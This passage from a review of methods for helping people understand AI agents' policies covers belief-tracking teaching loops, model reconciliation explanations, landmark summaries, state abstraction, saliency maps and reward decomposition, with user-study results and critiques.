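| User's expectations | Gradually | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.68 |

Choosing examples by the user's expectations made no significant difference overall (p = 0.49). It raised average scores across the two ways of introducing features from 0.37 to 0.44 on hard tests (p = 0.048), but lowered them from 0.90 to 0.83 on easy tests (p = 0.002). Lee and colleagues suspect that the first few demonstrations differed too much from what people expected. The table fits this explanation, because the loss on easy tests comes from the group that was shown all the features together.

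Participants also rated the new method as more mentally demanding, replayed the demonstrations slightly more often and spent longer on each test (2.95 seconds compared with 2.49). They scored best on hard tests with the version that introduced features gradually, but found it the most demanding of the four.

The program predicts how hard a user will find a question by estimating the share of her possible beliefs that would lead her to the right answer. The smaller the share, the harder the question should be. The study confirmed these predictions. Participants were right in 86% of the scenes that the program classed as easy, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones. The predictions are useful for designing tests, since a user who has passed only easy tests may know very little.

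However, the program assumed that participants held all these beliefs and never checked whether they did. When choosing examples, it assumed that each participant drew every possible conclusion from every demonstration. When rating the tests, it assumed only that participants had learned whether each feature raised or lowered the robot's reward.

### A running estimate of what the user believes

Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, added the check. Their program follows each user's beliefs with a *particle filter*, a standard method for tracking something that can't be observed directly. Each particle is one set of reward weights that the user might believe in, and it carries a number for how plausible that belief currently is. (I.e. the particle's *plausibility* is separate from the reward weights it contains.)

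Each demonstration or wrong test answer gives an inequality, as in the mud example. Particles that satisfy the inequality keep their plausibility. For the others, it falls exponentially with their distance from the boundary:

$$\text{new plausibility} \;\propto\; \text{old plausibility} \times \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \cdot x \ge 0 \\ e^{\kappa\, (c \cdot x)} & \text{if } c \cdot x < 0 \end{cases}$$

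Here x is the particle, c is the direction of the inequality, and κ sets how steep the fall is. No belief's probability reaches zero, so a belief that has become very unlikely can recover if the user's answers support it.

A simplified version has four particles, which set the penalty for crossing mud at 1, 3, 5 or 8 actions. Suppose a particle's plausibility halves for every action by which it misses the limit. The user watches the two mud demonstrations and then takes a test. She predicts that the robot will make a four-action detour, but it would drive through the mud. Her answer suggests that she thinks the penalty is at least four actions.

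| | Mud costs 1 | 3 (true) | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| After the two-action detour (at least 2) | 14% | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| After the drive through mud (at most 4) | 24% | 48% | 24% | 3% |
| After her wrong answer (at least 4) | 6% | 44% | 44% | 6% |

Before the test, the program assigned the highest probability to her having understood. Now it assigns equal probability to her thinking that mud costs 5, so it looks for another scene where someone with that belief would expect the wrong route. To choose examples, the program samples beliefs that are far apart, since people with similar beliefs would mostly expect the same route.

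As evidence builds up, a few particles can hold nearly all the plausibility, so the rest contribute little. The program monitors this with the *effective sample size*, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared plausibilities. In the example, it falls from 4 at the start to about 2.5 after the test. When it drops below a threshold, the program draws a new set of particles, with more of them where plausibility was high. The driving study by Huang and colleagues instead kept a fixed list of candidate weights and changed only their probabilities.

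Sometimes an answer conflicts with nearly all of the program's estimate of the user's beliefs. All the likely particles then become less plausible, and if their total plausibility falls below another threshold, the program resets the filter. A model based on exact inference can't handle such a conflict, because there may be no set of weights that satisfies both the demonstrations and the answer. But the filter can't distinguish a false belief from a careless answer, so a slip could also trigger a reset.

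A related method looks for surprising examples without dividing beliefs by inequalities. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein describe it in their *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization*, a paper in *ToM4AI 2025*, which Alon, Barnby and colleagues edited. They model the user as expecting the agent to choose better actions more often, but not always. The score for showing action a in state s is

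$$\frac{P(a \mid s, R^{*})}{\text{average of } P(a \mid s, R) \text{ over rewards } R \text{ that the user may believe in}}$$

where R\* is the agent's true reward. If an action has a probability of 0.9 under the true reward and the user gives it 0.3, the score is 3. If she also gives it 0.9, the score is only 1. The program plans a whole sequence of actions with a high total score, and it doesn't need the true reward to be on a list of candidates.

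The ratio can favour unusual behaviour, though. An action with a probability of 0.2 under the true reward and 0.02 under the user's beliefs scores 10, so the program may show something the agent seldom does. Choudhury and colleagues report better estimates of the reward on a small grid with three goals, but they have not tested the method on people. The method also depends on an assumption about what the user believes, and includes no questions to the user to check this assumption.

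### Lessons, tests and corrections

The 2024 program by Lee and colleagues teaches in a loop:

1. **Lesson.** It shows demonstrations about one aspect of the policy, such as the lower and then the upper limit on the cost of mud.
2. **Test.** The user predicts the robot's route in a new scene. The scene looks unlike the demonstrations and contains distracting details, so that she can't simply match pictures.
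3. **Feedback.** If she is wrong, the program shows her how her route differs from the robot's.
4. **Remedial example.** It shows a visually simple demonstration aimed at her mistake and tests her again. If she is still wrong, it gives her more tests with feedback, but no more demonstrations, until she gets one right.

It then moves on to the next lesson. The design draws on two ideas from education research: that people learn best from material slightly beyond what they already understand, and that answering questions helps them learn, apart from what the answers reveal about their understanding.

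To test the loop, the researchers recruited 206 people online and taught each about the delivery and skateboard robots. One group had the full loop, another had the lessons, tests and feedback but no remedial examples, and a third saw a fixed curriculum of demonstrations chosen by the 2022 method. The researchers removed two people from the full-loop group, which left 68 in each group.

Afterwards, everyone predicted the robots' routes in six new scenes per task. Lee and colleagues scored these predictions by regret, the reward the robot would lose by taking the predicted route instead of its own.

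| | Average regret, both tasks |
|---|---|
| Full loop | 0.24 |
| Tests and feedback only | 0.29 |
| Fixed curriculum | 0.42 |

Regret was 43% lower with the full loop than with the fixed curriculum (p = 0.027). The middle group did not differ significantly from either of the others.

Most of the gain came from the skateboard task, which was harder because the skateboard's value depends on both how far away it is and how far the robot then has to go. Average regret in that task was 0.33 with the full loop and 0.62 with the fixed curriculum (p = 0.014). Going by the published averages, the gap in the delivery task was much smaller, about 0.15 compared with 0.22.

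Of the 70 people who began in the full-loop group, 69 failed at least one test during the lessons, which shows how often a fixed curriculum would leave gaps. The researchers excluded the other participant, who passed every test and so never needed a remedial example. The tests were meant to be challenging, but the participants had just seen demonstrations that should have taught them the answers.

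The groups had the same median number of interactions, 11 in the delivery task and 22 in the skateboard task, so the full loop didn't do better simply by showing people more. But some of the improvement may be due to practice, because the fixed-curriculum group only watched demonstrations while the other two practised predicting routes, which the final test also required. Tests and feedback alone account for 0.13 of the 0.18 difference in regret, although this part was not significant by itself.

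The study also can't show how much the particle filter contributed. That would take a comparison with a group whose remedial examples came from a fixed list, without any estimate of what each person believed.

Participants did not notice the benefit. The groups did not differ in how well they thought they understood the robots' strategies (p = 0.41) or in how much they thought each interaction had helped. In the skateboard task, people who had tests and feedback but no remedial examples found the teaching less usable than people with the fixed curriculum did, and several asked for more demonstrations. Lee and colleagues suggest that it is frustrating to learn that you have misunderstood something and then get no further help.

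### Asking people to explain mistakes

In a thesis finished in May 2025, Narayan tried to improve the tests. In mathematics lessons, pupils who explain and correct wrong answers sometimes remember the material better later, even if they do no better at first. Narayan adapted this exercise for the delivery and skateboard robots. All participants received lessons, tests and feedback from a fixed curriculum. The researchers generated it with the particle filter but did not adjust it to individual answers, so the experiment tested ways of asking questions and did not test ways of tracking a user's beliefs.

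A control group of 14 people predicted the robot's route in each test. A group of 13 also explained their predictions in writing. The remaining 12 saw an incorrect route, explained what was wrong with it, and then gave the correct route and their reasons. The incorrect routes came from Lee and colleagues' data, where many of the people who failed a test had made the same mistake. Choosing routes this way targets the most common misunderstandings, which takes less work than tracking each person's beliefs.

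All 39 people took a test straight after the lessons, and 30 of them took a second test 24 to 36 hours later. The type of question had no significant effect on the number of correct routes in either test (p = 0.53 and p = 0.87). Both groups that wrote explanations improved slightly between the two tests, while the control group got slightly worse, but these differences were not significant either (p = 0.59 for correct routes and p = 0.23 for regret).

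The thesis's abstract overstates the findings when it says they suggest better retention. Only eight people remained in the self-explanation group for the second test, and those who came back may have been the most motivated. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40. Some participants also wrote very short or nonsensical explanations, so they may not have done the extra thinking that the method relies on.

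The explanations reveal a limit of the particle filter, which assumes that people reason about rewards and costs. One participant wrote, "I simply followed the demonstration I was given previously." The filter would attribute this person's wrong answer to a mistaken belief about the cost of mud, which the person might not hold, and would choose a remedial example to correct it.

### Asking first, then choosing examples

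PPS, a 2024 method by Qian and colleagues, also uses questions to estimate what a person believes, but it works with a list of complete policies instead of reward weights. It asks the person what the robot would do in situations where these policies differ, and picks the questions whose answers should best reveal which policy she thinks the robot follows. It then shows her the examples that should most increase her belief in the robot's real policy.

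PPS allows for the possibility that she doesn't understand an example. Let p be the probability that she does. Her expected belief in the real policy is then

$$p \times (\text{belief if she understands}) + (1-p) \times (\text{belief before the example})$$

Suppose the user gives the real policy a probability of 0.4, and an example would raise this to 0.8 if she understood it. The program assumes that she understands it with probability p, which starts at 0.5, so it predicts that her belief will reach only 0.6. It then sets p to the share of questions she has answered correctly.

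Unlike the methods of Lee and colleagues, PPS doesn't assume that the robot acts optimally. It could therefore teach a supervisor about a faulty robot, but only if someone has already thought of the fault and put the faulty policy on the list.

Estimating people's beliefs proved difficult. Qian and colleagues told 33 people what a robot's objectives were and asked them 12 questions about its behaviour. The program then used their answers to estimate which policy had been described to each person. In a rescue task, where the robot did several jobs in a set order, it chose the correct policy for 12 people and a very similar one for another seven. In a navigation task, it chose the correct policy for only two people and a very similar one for 12.

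The program may not have been at fault. People answered only about six of the 12 navigation questions in line with the description, so many may not have believed the agent followed the policy that the researchers counted as correct. The choice between two very similar policies may also matter less than the low count suggests, because they gave the same action in more than 95% of states.

A second experiment tested whether personalised examples help. Thirty students learned how a robot behaved, and then heard that a software update might have changed its behaviour. Half saw examples of the new behaviour that PPS had chosen using their answers, and the other half saw examples chosen without using their answers. Both groups answered questions during the lessons, without feedback, so this is a better test of personalisation than the 2024 study by Lee and colleagues, in which only some groups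 had practice.

Students with personalised examples were better at identifying and ranking the robot's objectives, scoring 86% compared with 71% in the navigation task and 88% compared with 77% in the rescue task. They also predicted individual actions better. Qian and colleagues call the gains on objectives significant but give no p-values, and with 15 students in each group the size of the effect is very uncertain.

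The earlier study by Qian and Unhelkar let users do the personalising, by mixing examples they chose themselves with examples the program chose. It found no significant difference overall, but with a robot that sorted recycling, people who had the mixture predicted 90% of its actions correctly, compared with 68% for people who saw only examples chosen by the method of Huang and colleagues. Only eight people used each method with that robot.

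The same study shows how much a user's expectations matter. Many participants found the recycling robot intuitive, even though it had about 80,000 states. They had more trouble with a navigation robot that had only 400, possibly because it sometimes drove backwards. A program that judged difficulty by the number of states would have spent the most time on the recycling robot, which participants found easier.

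### Whether the gain is worth the user's time

Tests take time that a user could spend watching more examples. In the PPS experiment, each student answered 18 questions per robot and saw 12 examples. When Qian and colleagues asked how the students would prefer to divide their time, 16 of the 30 chose three-quarters on examples and a quarter on questions, and eight chose an even split. The experiment did not test whether students would have done as well with more examples and no questions.

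The study by Lee and colleagues comes closer to that comparison, because its fixed-curriculum group saw extra demonstrations instead of taking tests. The full loop still worked better. But predicting a route probably takes longer than watching one, so equal numbers of interactions don't mean equal time. The medians also don't show how much people differed, since anyone who kept failing had to keep answering questions.

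The loop is most useful when the policy is hard to learn and mistakes have serious consequences. For a simple policy like the delivery robot's, a fixed summary gives people most of the same understanding in less time. Another option that takes little effort is to let users choose some examples themselves. Three-quarters of the participants in Qian and Unhelkar's study wanted both kinds of example and preferred to set the balance themselves. This relies on users knowing what they don't know, and the test failures in the full-loop group give some reason to doubt that they do.

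Testing can also help an employer judge who is ready to oversee an agent. People's own ratings did not reflect how much better the full-loop group had learned, so asking supervisors whether they understand the agent would reveal little. Their predictions of what it will do in new situations would be better evidence. If the agent changed with every software update, the tests would have to be repeated. The only study here that checked what people remembered did so after about a day.

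None of these programs can correct a belief it cannot represent. Lee and colleagues told participants in advance which features affected the robot's choices, so the filter only had to track how much weight people thought each one had. If a user thinks the robot avoids mud only when it is wet and slippery, no particle matches her belief. The program will keep adjusting its estimate of how much weight she thinks mud has, but her mistake is thinking that it matters whether the mud is wet.

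## Users who have a different picture of the task

A user can know exactly what an agent is trying to achieve and still misread its behaviour because she is wrong about the world. Suppose a rescue robot has to reach a room in a damaged building in as few moves as possible, and it takes nine. Its supervisor has an old floor plan and thinks the robot could get there in four moves along a corridor or six through a side door. She doesn't know that rubble blocks the corridor, that the side door is locked, or that the robot's radio is weak.

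If she only watches the robot, she may decide that it is faulty or built to avoid corridors and doors. Further demonstrations could reinforce this mistake, because every new detour would look like more evidence for it. Telling her two facts about the building would clear up the confusion.

### Finding the smallest correction

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and their co-authors developed a way to find such facts, called *model reconciliation*. As Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, describe it, the program has two *task models*, one for the agent and one for the user. A task model lists the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, changes and costs. The agent's plan is the best one in its own model. An explanation is a set of corrections that makes the plan the best one in the user's model too, and the shortest explanation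 solves

$$\min_{E} |E| \quad \text{such that} \quad C(\pi^{*}, M_U + E) = \min_{\pi} C(\pi, M_U + E)$$

Here M_U is the user's task model, and E is a set of corrections, each replacing one of her beliefs with the agent's. π\* is now the agent's plan, and C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M. The cost is infinite if the plan would not work in that model.

The program searches through possible versions of the user's model. It starts with her current beliefs and tries single corrections, then pairs, then larger sets. It works out the best plan for each version and stops when no plan is better than the agent's. To save time, it first tries corrections that concern actions in the agent's plan or in the plan the user expects, so in the rescue example it would try the correction about the rubble before the one about the radio.

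| Corrections | Best route in the user's model | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| None | Corridor | 4 |
| Weak radio | Corridor | 4 |
| Locked door | Corridor | 4 |
| Rubble | Side door | 6 |
| Rubble and locked door | The robot's route | 9 |

Two of the three facts are enough to justify the robot's route. The program leaves out the radio because it makes no difference to the route. But a supervisor who expects to be able to call the robot back may need to know about the radio more than about the door. The method picks the facts that justify a plan, which may not be the facts someone needs to supervise the robot.

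How many corrections the method can leave out depends on the task. Chakraborti and colleagues tested it on standard planning problems, and created each user's model by deleting random parts of the agent's. In a rover task the two models differed in ten ways, but one or two corrections were enough. In a logistics task they differed in five ways, and the shortest explanation had four or five corrections. The search also slows down quickly as the number of differences grows. For one block-stacking problem it took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

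### Explanations that later facts can undo

An explanation that satisfies a user can stop working when she learns something else. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. To deliver a block, Fetch picks it up, tucks its arm, drives and puts the block down. A user who knows none of this will think tucking the arm is a waste of time.

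Telling the user that Fetch can't drive until it has tucked in its arm is enough to justify its plan. But suppose she later learns that it must also crouch. She still thinks that tucking and crouching are separate actions, so she expects Fetch to do both, and the plan that made sense to her before now looks as though it will fail.

An explanation is *monotonic* if no further correction can undo it. Chakraborti and colleagues explain Fetch's plan with two corrections: tucking the arm makes Fetch crouch, and Fetch must crouch to drive. The plan remains a best plan whatever else the user learns about the robot. However, it is only tied for best, so she could still ask why Fetch doesn't crouch without tucking its arm. Replacing the second correction with the fact that Fetch must tuck its arm to drive would answer that question, and the explanation would still be monotonic.

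The method treats these two explanations as equally good because both have two corrections, but people may not. *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021) mentions an earlier study in which people sometimes interpreted formally equivalent explanations differently and seemed to prefer explanations about the effects of actions.

To find a monotonic explanation, the program starts instead with the agent's model and puts the user's mistakes back, looking for the largest set that does no harm in any combination. The explanation covers the rest. In the rescue example, the only harmless mistake is the one about the radio, so the explanation consists of the rubble and the locked door, as before. If a set of mistakes spoils the plan, the program can skip every larger set that contains it. In four block-stacking problems with ten differences,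 it had to examine only 32 to 128 of the 1,024 possible models. Even so, finding a monotonic explanation took 35 minutes in one of the rover problems, while finding the shortest explanation took less than two.

### Tests with people

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), which shares its main title with the 2017 paper, noted that researchers did not seem to have tested these algorithms on people before. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati describe two studies set in a simulated search-and-reconnaissance mission. In the first, students played the robot. They saw the true map of a building and a teammate's outdated map, and marked changes on the outdated map to convince the teammate that the robot's plan was correct and the best available. Each student explained 12 plans.

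Twelve of the students had no other instructions, and most often marked every difference between the maps. Another ten were also told to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations matched the shortest sufficient ones. So people can produce explanations like the program's, but they don't seem to do so unless asked to be brief. In both groups, more students thought the map changes were necessary than thought they were sufficient, and many in the first group added their own comments.

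The researchers acknowledge that they had shown the students how to mark changes on a map, so we can't know from the study whether people would choose to explain plans this way.

In the second study, participants played the human commander. They looked at the robot's plan, could ask for an explanation, and then judged whether the plan was the best one. Sreedharan and his co-authors conclude that people understand these explanations and believe they are needed.

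*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) cites such studies as evidence that model reconciliation is a natural and effective way to explain plans. This seems to overstate what they show. On a map, users can easily see a blocked path and work out its consequences, whereas the formal method assumes that they can find the best plan in any task as reliably as the agent can. Judging a displayed plan is also easier than predicting what the robot will do next, which is what a policy summary is meant to help users do.

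### When the agent has to guess what the user believes

All of this requires an accurate estimate of the user's task model, which the program seldom has. Suppose it wrongly assumes that the supervisor knows the door is locked. It will tell her only about the rubble, so she will still expect the six-move route, and the robot's nine moves will make no sense to her. The opposite mistake, telling her something she already knows, wastes a little of her time. When it is unclear whether she knows something, it is therefore usually safer for the program to assume that she doesn't.

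Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation*, present a method for explaining a plan when the agent is unsure how the user understands the task. In their example, a robot is unsure about four of its commander's beliefs, so she could have any of 2⁴ = 16 task models. The program looks for a single explanation that works for all sixteen. It finds one with three corrections, one of which the commander already knew.

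The number of models doubles with each uncertain belief, but the program needs to check only two of them. In the easiest model, every uncertain belief takes the value that makes the task easier, and in the hardest, every one takes the value that makes it harder. If the agent's plan works in the hardest model and no plan beats it in the easiest, it is the best plan in every model in between. In tests with 16 models, this method took about 290 seconds on average, compared with about 940 for finding a separate explanation for each model.

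The program can also ask the user what she believes, and then leave out what she already knows. The 2021 paper reports results for 30 test problems in which three of the user's beliefs were uncertain. Counting questions and corrections together, asking made the exchange longer than an explanation that required no questions in 19 of the problems, and shorter in only four. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) also allows for uncertainty, by assigning probabilities to the user's possible beliefs.

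Like the programs that track a user's beliefs, these methods can't correct a belief that nobody has thought to include, such as the idea that a ladder reaches the room in two moves.

Another approach is to predict people's reactions without working out their beliefs. Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, trained a program on people's judgements of whether each step of a robot's behaviour made sense after they had read certain messages. It then chooses the set of messages m that minimises

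$$\text{cost}(m) + \alpha \sum_{i} \big(1 - L(\text{step}_i, m)\big)$$

where L is 1 if the program predicts that the user will find step i understandable after reading m, and 0 if not. The factor α sets how much a puzzling step matters compared with the cost of another message.

The researchers recruited 45 people online to watch a warehouse robot that detoured to a station despite having a full battery, because it was carrying a fragile box that needed inspection. They dropped seven people who had found nothing puzzling in the first run. For the remaining 38, the predictor's score averaged 0.935 on data held back from its training. It also found a shorter explanation than the formal method would give. People only needed to be told that fragile boxes need inspection, because they could then work out that this box must be fragile.

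The score is hard to interpret, since most steps on a sensible route are unremarkable and a program that called every step understandable might also do well. The participants were also unusually alike, having all read the same briefing and taken a practice test on it, and the method assumes that future users will know roughly what earlier ones knew. More seriously for supervision, the method doesn't require the messages to be true, so a false message that stopped people being puzzled would count as a success. Chakraborti and colleagues rule this out by allowing only corrections that agree with the agent's model.

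*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) argues that users of an assistive robot can't realistically be expected to spell out everything they believe. It uses a language model to compare a user's question with the robot's own data and predict where the user and the robot disagree. If the supervisor asks why the rescue robot didn't take the corridor, she probably thinks the corridor is clear. But her question doesn't show what she believes about the door, so she may have to ask again when the robot doesn't use the door either.

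Language models may also need prompting to use what they can infer. In *BASIS* (2026), a benchmark of how well they take a user's beliefs into account, models generally gave better solutions when explicitly prompted to infer those beliefs first. Their performance also depended on their knowledge of the subject.

*Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) rejects modelling the user in its setting, where a person and an AI system hand tasks over to each other. It argues that a model of the person taking over would be "an unverifiable estimate", and that researchers could judge the results only by making further assumptions. Its system instead compiles an account of the task's current state and records the source of each piece of information. This makes sense when the account is short enough to read. A user model is more useful when there is far too much to tell, but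 a wrong guess about the user is then also more likely to leave out something important.

The agent can be wrong as well. Suppose a faulty sensor makes the rescue robot treat a clear corridor as blocked. The supervisor's floor plan is right, but model reconciliation would change it to match the robot's, and she would lose the one belief that could have alerted her to the fault. Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that the agent can only explain what it believes to be true. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a dialogue in which either side can challenge and update the other's model. This is better for a supervisor, as long as she sees the disagreement before anyone resolves it.

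### Landmarks

A summary that describes the agent's behaviour in broad terms can be written without guessing what the user believes. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2020), in *TLdR*, point out that summaries designed to let people fill in the rest of a policy, such as those of Lage and colleagues, rely on those people already knowing something about the task. Their own summaries, meant for people who may lack this knowledge, list *landmarks*, which are facts that must become true at some point on every successful run, and the order in which they become true.

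Their example is a digital assistant that plans a trip to catch a flight. The full policy has branches for delays, traffic and weather. The summary lists only the landmarks the traveller will reach, in order: a certain station, the shuttle station, the airport, the gate and the plane. Boarding the plane is a landmark of the task because every policy that catches the flight must include it. Other landmarks are specific to a policy. If this policy always uses a taxi, being in a taxi is a landmark of the policy, even though other policies would use the bus.

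To find landmarks, the program turns the policy into a simpler planning problem with one action for each state that the agent can reach. Each action makes true everything that could result from the agent's choice in that state, and never makes anything false. Any fact that every solution to this simpler problem relies on must also occur on every successful run of the real policy, so it is a true landmark. The method can miss some landmarks.

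The summaries can be very short. In one set of benchmark problems, the policies covered an average of 3,973 states and had about six landmarks, not counting the start and the goal. The task itself had no landmarks beyond those two, so all of the others were specific to the policy. The method also doesn't assume that the policy is good, which is an advantage over model reconciliation and most goal-inference methods when the agent may be faulty.

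Sreedharan and his co-authors tested whether people think in terms of landmarks. They showed each of 60 people a policy for travelling or for delivering a package, and asked them to choose four of 13 facts as subgoals for a summary. After the researchers excluded those who got a factual question wrong, the remaining 41 people had chosen landmarks 125 times out of 164, or 76%. Random choices would have produced 46% in the travel task and 38% in the delivery task. The study shows a clear preference for landmarks, but it doesn't show that reading a list of them helps anyone predict what the agent will do.

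A landmark summary may not help in the cases that matter most. It leaves out everything that happens on only some runs, so the traveller doesn't learn what the assistant will do if the shuttle breaks down. It also excludes runs that never reach the goal, so a policy that strands the traveller half the time could have exactly the same landmarks as one that always gets her to the plane.

More complex landmarks can restore some of the detail. For example, "at the north gate or the south gate" is a landmark if every run passes through one of the two. Sreedharan and his co-authors prove that such landmarks can cover every state in a policy, but the summary would be about as hard to read as the policy. They suggest letting the user pick two neighbouring landmarks and computing new ones between them. The method is least useful when there is little randomness, because every run is nearly the same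 and almost every state is a landmark.

### States described in the user's terms

Landmarks shorten the description of a run, while an *abstract state* simplifies the description of each moment by grouping situations that match on a few features the user recognises. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (2023) describes a team of agents by which of them has completed which tasks. It then counts how often the team moves from one abstract state to another, which produces a graph that a person can follow without knowing anything about the agents' raw inputs. Saulières lists nine works that approximate a trained policy with some kind of graph.

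The features need to be ones people understand. In *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Topin and Veloso (2019) note that one earlier method places states close together if the agent behaves similarly in them, but leaves a person to group the states and work out what each group has in common.

Grouping states can hide the reason for an action. Suppose the rescue robot forces wooden doors open and goes around metal ones, and 70% of the doors are wooden. If the summary groups both kinds as "at a closed door", it will show the robot forcing the door 70% of the time. A supervisor would think that the robot acts partly at random, even though it follows a strict rule.

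It can also suggest behaviour that never happens. For example, the robot might start half of its runs with a full battery and half with a low one. It always enters the hall first, then searches if the battery was full or recharges if it was low. If the graph shows the battery at the start but has only one state for the hall, half of the runs will lead from the hall to the charger. Someone who multiplies the probabilities along the path will conclude that the robot starts with a full battery and then recharges in a quarter of its runs, although it never does this.

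The best level of detail depends on the user. Sreedharan and his co-authors give the example of a planetary rover, where an engineer wants to know about fuel and a geologist wants to know about rock samples. *Using State Abstractions to Compute Personalized Contrastive Explanations* (2021) adjusts the level of detail to suit the person who asks. Finding the best abstraction is NP-hard, but a greedy search can come close.

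Model reconciliation can also use a coarser user model, but the 2021 paper's version creates it by removing facts from the agent's model. That suits a user who notices less than the agent does, but not one who notices different things, like the gridworld participants who relied on a tile's position when the agent relied on its colour. The goal-inference methods have the same problem, because they assume that the user already knows which features matter.

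If the rescue robot stays out of rooms where its sensor detects gas, and the supervisor has only a floor plan, she will see it enter some rooms and avoid others that look identical to her. Describing its behaviour in terms of the floor plan won't help, because the plan doesn't show which rooms contain gas, and showing her more rooms won't help either. Somebody has to tell her that the robot can detect gas.

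## Adding reasons, words and questions to demonstrations

A clip of the rescue robot turning away from a room doesn't show that it has detected gas. Even well-chosen clips leave the viewer to work out what the agent noticed, what reward it expected, and what it does in situations the clips omit. Researchers have tried to fill these gaps by marking the parts of the screen that influenced the agent, charting the rewards it expects, describing its policy in words, and letting people choose which clips to see. All of these take extra attention, so they are worthwhile only if they help people understand the agent better than good clips alone do.

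### Marking what influenced the agent

A *saliency map* highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a neural network's output. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020) added such maps to clips of agents playing Ms. Pac-Man.

To make a map, their program starts with the Q-value of the action the agent chose. It divides this number among the neurons in the previous layer, then divides each neuron's share among the layer before that, and so on back to the pixels. Normally, a neuron's inputs receive shares in proportion to how much they contributed, and any with a negative contribution receive nothing. For example, if a neuron has a share of 6 and its four inputs contributed 3, 2, 1 and −1, they receive 3, 2, 1 and 0.

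In Ms. Pac-Man, this rule highlights nearly every object on the screen. Huber and colleagues therefore gave the biggest contributor the whole share in most of the image-processing layers. In the example, the first input would receive all 6. The resulting maps focus on the area around Pac-Man.

The researchers checked that the maps reflected what the network had learned by replacing its weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. The maps changed, as they should, but depended too little on the last layers, which convert what the network has detected into a value for each action. A map for moving left may therefore look much like a map for moving right. A map can show that a ghost influenced the agent, but not whether the agent was fleeing the ghost or chasing it.

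The experiment used three agents. One played for the normal score, one earned points only for eating power pills, and one lost an extra 100 points whenever a ghost caught it. The 134 participants saw five clips of each agent. The clips were chosen at random or by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and shown with or without saliency maps. Participants described each agent's strategy, chose up to three objects they thought mattered most to it, and compared how well the agents played.

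People who saw the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips did better on both tasks and were more satisfied. The maps helped people identify some aspects of the agents' strategies, but in most cases did not significantly improve performance.

One possible reason is that people find it hard to read a changing map on top of a moving picture. Another is that knowing what influenced an agent is not enough to explain its choice. For example, if a map for the delivery robot highlighted the red light, a supervisor might be reassured even if the robot was about to cross.

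### Splitting the agent's expected reward

*Reward decomposition* shows which rewards make one action look better than another. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each type of reward, and chooses the action with the highest total:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

Here c stands for one type of reward. The delivery robot's Q-values at the red light would split like this:

| | Waiting | Crossing |
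|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 20 | 20 |
| Time | −5 | −4 |
| Collision | 0 | −10 |
| **Total** | **15** | **6** |

For the faulty robot whose training never included a collision, the collision value for crossing would be 0 and the total would be 16. A supervisor who saw these numbers as a bar chart could tell that the robot crosses to save a minute and expects no harm from it, which a saliency map wouldn't show her. But the summary has to include the red light for her to see this, and a summary based on Q-value gaps would leave it out.

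Each bar also combines how likely an outcome is with how many points the agent would gain or lose from it. A collision bar of −10 could mean a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 points or a certain loss of 10.

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested the bars in two studies. The first used four simulated cars that earned different rewards for changing lanes, speeding up and keeping to the right-hand lane. The second used three Ms. Pac-Man agents that favoured normal pills, power pills or the blue ghosts that Pac-Man can eat. After exclusions, the first study had 127 participants and the second had 159. Participants had to say which reward in each pair the agent put first, or whether it was indifferent.

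Participants saw situations chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS or by random selection, which favours common situations. Half the groups saw short videos, and the others saw still images with reward bars. The bars significantly improved accuracy in both studies, however the situations were chosen (p < 0.02 for every comparison with videos in the driving study and p < 0.001 in the Pac-Man study). Without bars, HIGHLIGHTS did better than random selection in Ms. Pac-Man (p = 0.002) but not in the driving task. With bars, the choice of situations made no significant difference overall in either study.

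HIGHLIGHTS may still have helped when an agent's priorities were close. One car earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw its bars in HIGHLIGHTS situations were right 55% of the time, compared with 44% for those who saw bars in random situations. But the confidence intervals overlap, and this was only one of several agents.

The studies show that people can read an agent's priorities from a chart of those priorities, a task that favours the chart. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well. For Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers also worked out the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which the bars display. Neither study tested whether people could predict what the agent would do next.

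A large bar doesn't always mean that the agent would choose that reward in a direct comparison, either. A Pac-Man maze has far more normal pills than power pills, so most of an agent's expected points can come from normal pills even though each one is worth less.

The bars made people more accurate than the HIGHLIGHTS videos did but, as in earlier studies, the improvement did not show in their ratings of confidence and satisfaction.

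### Describing the policy in words

Saliency maps and reward bars explain one moment at a time, so the viewer still has to find the pattern. Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Words*, use a language model to describe the pattern for her. Their system, SySLLM, works in four steps:

1. **Record the agent.** The researchers used 50 runs for each small grid task, such as finding a key and unlocking a door, and five much longer runs for Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft.
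2. **Turn each step into text.** Hand-written rules describe what the agent observes and does, for example that it faces a locked door with a key to its left and moves forward.
3. **Summarise the text.** A language model (GPT-4 Turbo) receives these descriptions, the rewards and an account of the task. If the record is too long, it summarises the parts and then summarises the summaries.
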